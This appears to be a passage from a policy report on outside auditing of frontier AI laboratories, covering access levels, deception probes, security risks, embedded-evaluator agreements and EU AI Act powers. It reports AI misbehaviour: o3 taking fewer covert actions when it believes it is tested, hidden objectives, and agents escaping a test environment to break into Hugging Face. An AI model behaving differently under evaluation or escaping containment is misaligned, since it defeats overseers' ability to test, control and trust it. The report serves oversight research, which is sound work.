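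The lie detectors give a rough idea of how much data can substitute for access to hidden layers. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 exchanges and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer, although for Mistral more data could close the gap. Probes with 3,000 exchanges and one layer reached 0.98.

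Queries can replace access almost completely in the fairness task, but in the manipulation task no number of queries helps a probe that uses only verdicts. A laboratory that wants to keep its model's internals secret could therefore reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but that would not help an auditor looking for swapped answers.

This partly contradicts Charnock and colleagues' view that one kind of access can't replace another. Both claims could be right about their own examples, since counting outcomes and finding a hidden trigger are very different tasks.

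### Where the experiments stop

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and choosing a different answer from the one the model gave under neutral conditions. On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 with the most data, no better than guessing, and more access made the results worse.

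Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. Access to the model's internals gave the probes more detail from which to learn the wrong pattern. This is a serious problem for detecting deception with probes, because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for.

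The small classifiers are far smaller and simpler than frontier models. Each takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 parameters of its own. The fairness and manipulation results may hold for much larger models, but these experiments don't test that. Only the lie detection task used language models, and it relied on benchmark data.

The simulated auditors are also limited because a probe can't adapt its questions to unexpected answers or question an engineer. The researchers accept that other methods might do better with the same resources, so their figures are minimums for what an auditor could achieve. They did not vary the auditors' time or their access to documents, staff interviews, model weights or training data.

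The charts of level curves also need careful reading, because they show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, as measured on the test itself. Picking the best of many tries inflates every score, as it did on Arena's leaderboard. The effect is probably largest for combinations with little data, because their results vary more, so the charts may make scarce resources look easier to replace than they are. The researchers also publish averages, which are a safer guide.

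### Hidden aims and models that recognise a test

Access to a model's training may matter most when an auditor doesn't know what is wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not. The result supports giving auditors deeper access for open-ended searches, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

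Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that this "evaluation awareness" undermines tests that examine only a model's answers, because the model might behave well during the audit and badly afterwards. Apollo tests models for deception and wrote the piece with AVERI, an auditing research institute whose staff also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

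Apollo's strongest evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on its o3 model. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model therefore took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested, so an ordinary test would have underestimated the rate.

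A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks. When it weakened the internal signals linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research draws three recommendations from this:

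1. Evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations.
2. If a laboratory can turn down a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.
3. Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the laboratory's own testers, unless the laboratory can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

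The evidence is stronger for chain-of-thought access than for access to activations. The o3 experiment shows that evaluators need to read and edit the chain of thought, which requires more than normal API access but not activations. The figures on activations come from a laboratory that studied its own models. They show that internals contain useful signals, but not how much more deception an outsider with the same access would find. The failure of Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors is a reason for doubt.

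Apollo goes further in saying that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always affects the results. That may be a sensible precaution in tests for deception, but the figures don't show that the assumption is true. Apollo also stands to gain, since deeper access would make its own work easier and more valuable.

Giving outside testers the same access as inside testers is probably the most practical of the proposals, because the laboratory has already built the tools and found them worth using. However, a laboratory might avoid building a tool so that it would not have to share it.

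### The security case against deep access

Laboratories have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. An evaluator with enough access could leak trade secrets, and a thief could steal the evaluator's password. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. A firm that audits several laboratories might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff have to supervise visitors and answer their questions, which is harder in the weeks before a launch. If the model keeps changing during those weeks, the evaluator may test a different version from the one the company releases.

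*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts these dangers by type of access. Its access–risk matrix, shown in part in the table, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts from laboratories, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. The three researchers work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project.

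| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Copying how it was built | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
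| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "High" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings are expert judgements. The researchers call them indicative and warn that some of the threats are hypothetical.

The matrix shows that risk depends on what the access allows, not just on whether it is black-box or white-box. Queries help an attacker get round safeguards and make distillation possible. The ability to change a model carries the most risk overall. Reading test results carries much less, though leaked results could still show attackers where the weaknesses are.

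Hurel and colleagues illustrate each danger with a real case, but few of the cases involve evaluators. The closest is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is strong evidence against handing out copies of the weights, but weak evidence against letting an auditor study activations on the laboratory's own servers, where there is no copy to take away.

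### How to let auditors in

Most proposals would give auditors deeper access to a model without handing over its weights. An API can let them see the model's output probabilities and some internal signals, or fine-tune a copy that stays on the laboratory's servers. For the most sensitive work, an auditor can use a monitored computer at the company's offices. Companies considering a merger already use similar "clean rooms", where a small team sees confidential files but takes no part in commercial decisions that the files could influence.

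Hurel and colleagues match controls to particular risks. To guard against theft, they suggest systems that stop evaluators from exporting anything, and a duty to destroy data after the audit. To guard against stolen or forgotten accounts, they suggest security keys and passwords that expire automatically. Each evaluator's tier of access would depend on their vetting and the scope of the test. Confidentiality agreements would reinforce these controls.

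Charnock and colleagues suggest saving staff time by having one person at the laboratory deal with evaluators, and by having both sides adopt standard terms instead of negotiating each time. These measures only reduce the burden, and they would be harder for a small developer than for OpenAI.

Supervision can also damage an audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries. But a laboratory that reads the queries learns what the test contains, and could train its next model to pass it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that stop the laboratory from observing or influencing the tests. As a compromise, an independent body could keep the logs and open them only if it suspected a leak.

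Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, may eventually reduce the need for trust between auditors and laboratories. They can hide the auditor's questions from the laboratory and the model's weights from the auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, the non-profit OpenMined has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

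### Matching the access to the claim

Black-box access is enough for some audits, and more access can even make a detector worse. But auditors cannot answer some questions without records or model internals, however many queries the laboratory allows. The table lists the access that different claims probably require.

| Claim to check | Access that would probably be enough | Strength of the evidence |
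|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 99% of harmful requests | Thousands of queries to the version on sale | Strong, because it is a matter of counting |
| The model treats two groups alike | Many queries, with internals adding little | Good for small models, untested here on large ones |
| The model couldn't help with a cyberattack even if its safeguards failed | Unfiltered versions, fine-tuning and weeks of testing | Sound reasoning, but little measurement of how much each item adds |
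| The developer reported the model's real answers | Internals, or anonymous purchases after release | Simulations on small models |
| The model has no hidden aims | Internals, training data and an editable chain of thought | Suggestive, and even full access may miss them |
| The company has no undisclosed models | Compute records, logs and staff interviews | Strong that queries can't be enough, weaker that records always are |

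The minimum of 20 working days is less certain because none of the experiments varied the length of an audit. It is a reasonable convention, since evaluators with a week can do little beyond running the tests they already have.

An auditor should say which claim each item of access would help it check. This would protect the laboratory from open-ended demands and make a refusal easier to judge.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds its books. Their proposal includes a fair process for settling disputes. It would give a company a reason to explain its refusals, but only if the company had already agreed to an audit.

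## What access have laboratories given outside evaluators?

Laboratories decide which version of a model an outside evaluator may test, for how long, and how much of the evaluator's report the public can read. For years, most evaluators worked through an API in the last days before a release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let some evaluators work inside their companies.

### Days before a release

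Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, gives the same figure for new kinds of system in AEF-1, its standard for the conditions in which evaluators should work.

The table shows how much time some evaluators had. Most of the figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen collected them from published reports with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked them. The Astra figure comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

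| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
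| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |

None of these tests lasted 20 working days, and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came closest. The two shortest windows, counted in working days, are both from 2026, but the figures don't show a steady decline, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. The figures cover different kinds of test, and many other evaluators never published how long they had.

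SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed to five working days with Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then received four. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could not develop the experiments it needed in time.

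Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Competition gives laboratories an obvious reason to keep testing short. If they started the tests earlier, the model might still change before release. Refusing to sign off is one of the few ways an evaluator can put pressure on a laboratory, but an evaluator that refuses loses the work.

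OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors of o3 early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

### What evaluators could see and publish

Some evaluators have had much better access than the short deadlines suggest. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API that gave it the raw chain of thought. It had both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. But METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. That review may have served to protect the company's reputation as well as its trade secrets.

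These terms come from OpenAI, one of the more open companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers.

METR has also assessed companies without waiting for a model release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored their own use of AI. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, assessed Anthropic's report on its own risks in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

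In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how it monitors its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the exercise.

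| Date in 2026 | Exercise | What the evaluators received | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | METR's report on several developers | Internal models with raw chain of thought, and non-public information | Developers approved what non-public information METR could disclose |
| June | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, OpenAI's written answers | OpenAI approved the post |
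| July–August | METR and Redwood's study of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| October | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |

Anthropic did not use its veto or make any redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but not about the veto in general, because the public might never hear of a review that a laboratory had blocked. OpenAI's terms for the monitoring study had a similar weakness, because the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

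### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach and criticise its terms. Reuters and Mother Jones give more detail on how the investigation went.

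- OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They came back twice more, which made six days in all.
- They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved in the breach.
- They worked from records such as transcripts of the agents' activity. They noticed gaps in these, and a more complete set arrived only on their last visit.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

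The three researchers worked for six days, at most 18 person-days in total, and had a huge amount of material to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

The researchers could see from the transcripts what the agents did, but they could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to find out why. For example, if the model had behaved the same way without a particular instruction, they could have ruled out that instruction as the cause. The late transcripts are perhaps more worrying, because the researchers had to discover that the evidence was incomplete, and they would have had to report without the fuller set if they had been given only the two days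 first planned.

METR and Redwood praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided and stood by their findings. They said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Evaluators that depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody threatens them.

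### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory and has access to some of its internal systems and staff. This goes beyond the outside testing that laboratories had previously described. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trains its models, uses them internally and responds when something goes wrong.

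In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators inside the laboratories and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Altman made his pledge on 12 September, according to the blogger thezvi.

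The Hugging Face breach strengthened the case for embedding outside evaluators in laboratories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Embedding evaluators may also be safer for the laboratory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that a company can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls when they work in its own systems. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

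A public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

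Anthropic moved first, choosing Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September. NPR reported that Faculty's staff would have employee-like access, though Anthropic was still working out what they could see and how they would report. Accenture already had a separate partnership to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, a possible conflict of interest that the two companies did not mention in their press releases on the evaluation.

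### Who controls the report?

By early October, the evaluators and the laboratories were arguing over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

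Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

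Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the talks, but it had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the laboratory's consent. Such a clause is normal between technology companies, but it causes more trouble in an audit, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. For instance, the way a laboratory rewards its model during training may be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model learned to deceive.

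The companies' answers are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Even a laboratory that does not have to approve an evaluator's text can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so the evaluator's independence depends mostly on what counts as confidential and whether the evaluator may tell readers what is missing.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds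 that METR may explain publicly what kind of information it has removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

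### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

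ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. The table shows how the agreements differ.

| Evaluator | Length | Task and access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
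| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests and past transcripts | Researchers OpenAI provides to explain the work | One report. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
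| METR | No fixed length reported | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Interviews not on OpenAI's list | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | No fixed length reported | Faults that appear inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work | Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes |

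Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, of its monitoring, but they have not settled the scope.

Apollo's access to OpenAI covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about refusing sensible requests.

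OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But a whistleblower is unlikely to want the company to arrange the meeting.

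Apollo can't publish information it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

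The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It is weakest for things that nobody wrote down, which are what interviews are most useful for revealing. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined an attestation can't tell whether the subject was a serious lapse or a minor misunderstanding.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. These rights clearly improve on the terms of the July monitoring study, though readers will still have to take Apollo's word for some of its findings.

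Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about those results. This is a large gap, because outsiders have no other way to examine unreleased models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee.

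### Is this what Altman promised?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had seen auditors negotiate over small improvements in access while he worked there. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

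OpenAI's assessors have to stay within a scope they agreed to beforehand, whereas an employee can pursue any lead. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments in general.

The difference between proposed and actual access is clearest in the case of METR, which had published a proposal. Mother Jones quotes its October view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly and examine internal incidents like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave it one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

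| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Misbehaviour in one training run | A broad survey of misaligned behaviour |
| Access | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's |
| Freedom within the scope | METR chooses what to assess and publishes without approval | METR sets its own priorities within the run | Independent experiments |

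If METR could examine only one run, OpenAI's largest was a sensible choice. OpenAI also says that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its caution is understandable, given the security risks of deep access. The agreements still give evaluators more access than SecureBio had for Astra, which was a few days with an API, and they cover models during training.

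But Altman did not promise a pilot, and Anthropic had granted broader access a month earlier. Security alone therefore can't explain all the limits, unless OpenAI has risks that Anthropic doesn't. A new employee on OpenAI's safety team could presumably read Slack in their first week. OpenAI could make a stronger case by explaining which restrictions it intends to lift, and when.

Apollo's four months of access and Transluce's six weeks are much longer than a normal pre-release test, but they are not continuous, and a company's practices can change after the evaluators leave.

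### Who can become an evaluator?

The laboratories chose all these evaluators themselves, apparently without an open competition. Most already had a connection to the laboratory that chose them. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several studies of deception, and METR had tested OpenAI's models since at least 2024. Experience helps an evaluator ask good questions, and a laboratory has reason to trust people who have kept its secrets before. The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

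The laboratories also influence who does the work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for refusal, but a critic of the company may struggle to prove that it turned them down for another reason.

### Who pays?

Evaluators can depend on laboratories that do not pay them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees either, except that it has access to the companies' products without paying for all the compute it uses. It has acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

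Refusing payment protects an evaluator's independence, but it limits the job to evaluators with donors or another source of income. Suppose Tarn Assurance, the invented auditor from earlier, sent six people to a laboratory for four months. At an illustrative $20,000 per person per month, Tarn would spend $480,000, which few small firms could afford without charging for the work. If it charged the laboratory, it would have the same problem as financial auditors, whose clients are the companies they check.

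Other ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with laboratory staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably come into contact with the companies during their careers.

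Commercial ties are more serious. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, earns money by persuading businesses to use Anthropic's tools, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Thezvi also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may be valuable to OpenAI's researchers, but a firm that reports mainly to the laboratory does a different job from an auditor that reports to the public.

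OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers judge a report for themselves, but it can't help them much if every qualified evaluator has similar ties.

### A new or critical firm

Tarn would enter this market at a disadvantage. Anthropic requires new firms to get its approval before publishing, but does not require this of METR. Its reason is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. A new firm's first report may well contain errors that a more experienced firm would avoid. But a newcomer earns trust through its published work, and Anthropic could block an accurate, highly critical report that would have shown Tarn's future clients what it can do. Comments from Anthropic would be enough to correct mistakes without a right of approval.

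A rule against working at two laboratories at once would also affect firms differently. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could presumably negotiate an exception, or at least survive losing one of them. A firm with one client would have to keep that client happy, because it could not replace the work quickly.

A rejected applicant also has nowhere to complain. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because it has an agreement. A firm that OpenAI never invited can't use that procedure, and can't easily show that a less critical competitor received better treatment.

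New firms can start by evaluating models they can access without the developer's invitation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's June 2025 tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Both developers release their models' weights, so an evaluator can run the models on rented compute and publish what it likes. This work can show a firm's technical skill, but not whether it can keep a laboratory's secrets, which is probably what Anthropic and OpenAI most want to know.

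## Do auditors have a legal right of access?

Outside auditors have hardly any legal right to examine a laboratory's models or records. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest right, since it can send in experts of its own choice. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the laboratory will pick the auditor. Most other rules let the company decide on access.

The laws differ in who may demand access, what they may see and how soon, who chooses the evaluator, and what the penalty is for refusing. It also matters whether an auditor that no laboratory has hired can invoke the law itself.

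### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, and does so through its AI Office. It has four main powers:

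- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand the access it needs to do so.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may carry out an evaluation either to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the information it already has is not enough, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole from the most powerful models. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

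The Act mentions only APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the details, allows much broader access. This can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can extend to every level of access that the company's own employees have.

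Some of these rules address problems that evaluators face in voluntary tests. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and how many requests it must handle, and the company may not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. A company therefore could not easily comply by providing an account too slow to use. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging that would record the tests.

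Each decision sets its own deadline for access. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement.

The Commission also chooses the evaluators. It can appoint members of its scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office, or people who answer a public call. It must consider any shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but they could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with laboratories, though not against Tarn Assurance, the invented auditor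 from earlier sections. The laboratory can object to an expert but has no veto.

Tarn would then be working for the Commission, on a model and a question that the Commission had chosen. Tarn couldn't start an evaluation itself. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, and a company that builds products on a model can formally complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. Quillon, the invented start-up that runs on a laboratory's API, could therefore file such a complaint, but Tarn could not. If the Commission opens proceedings because of Quillon's complaint, it must hear Quillon before it closes them. Tarn can send the AI Office its findings, but the Office has no duty to act on them.

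### The first requests

The Commission's first reported use of these powers was to ask for information. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy. She said the Commission did not send them to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients, though that figure may cover only the copyright questions.

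The Commission did not name the companies that received its requests. Euractiv, a news site, asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, but none had replied by the time of publication. A Commission spokesperson stressed that these were only requests for information, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on a Ukrainian news site.

The Commission may evaluate a model for compliance with the EU AI Act only if the information it has is insufficient, so it makes sense to start by requesting information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the Act's enforcement. But outside auditors learn little from these requests, because they don't know which companies the Commission questioned and have no right to see the answers.

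### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators a larger role than the Act does. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on evaluators.

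Before releasing a model that could pose serious risks on a European scale, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory can skip this test if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It can also skip the test if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

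After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
- its chain of thought, where there is one
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

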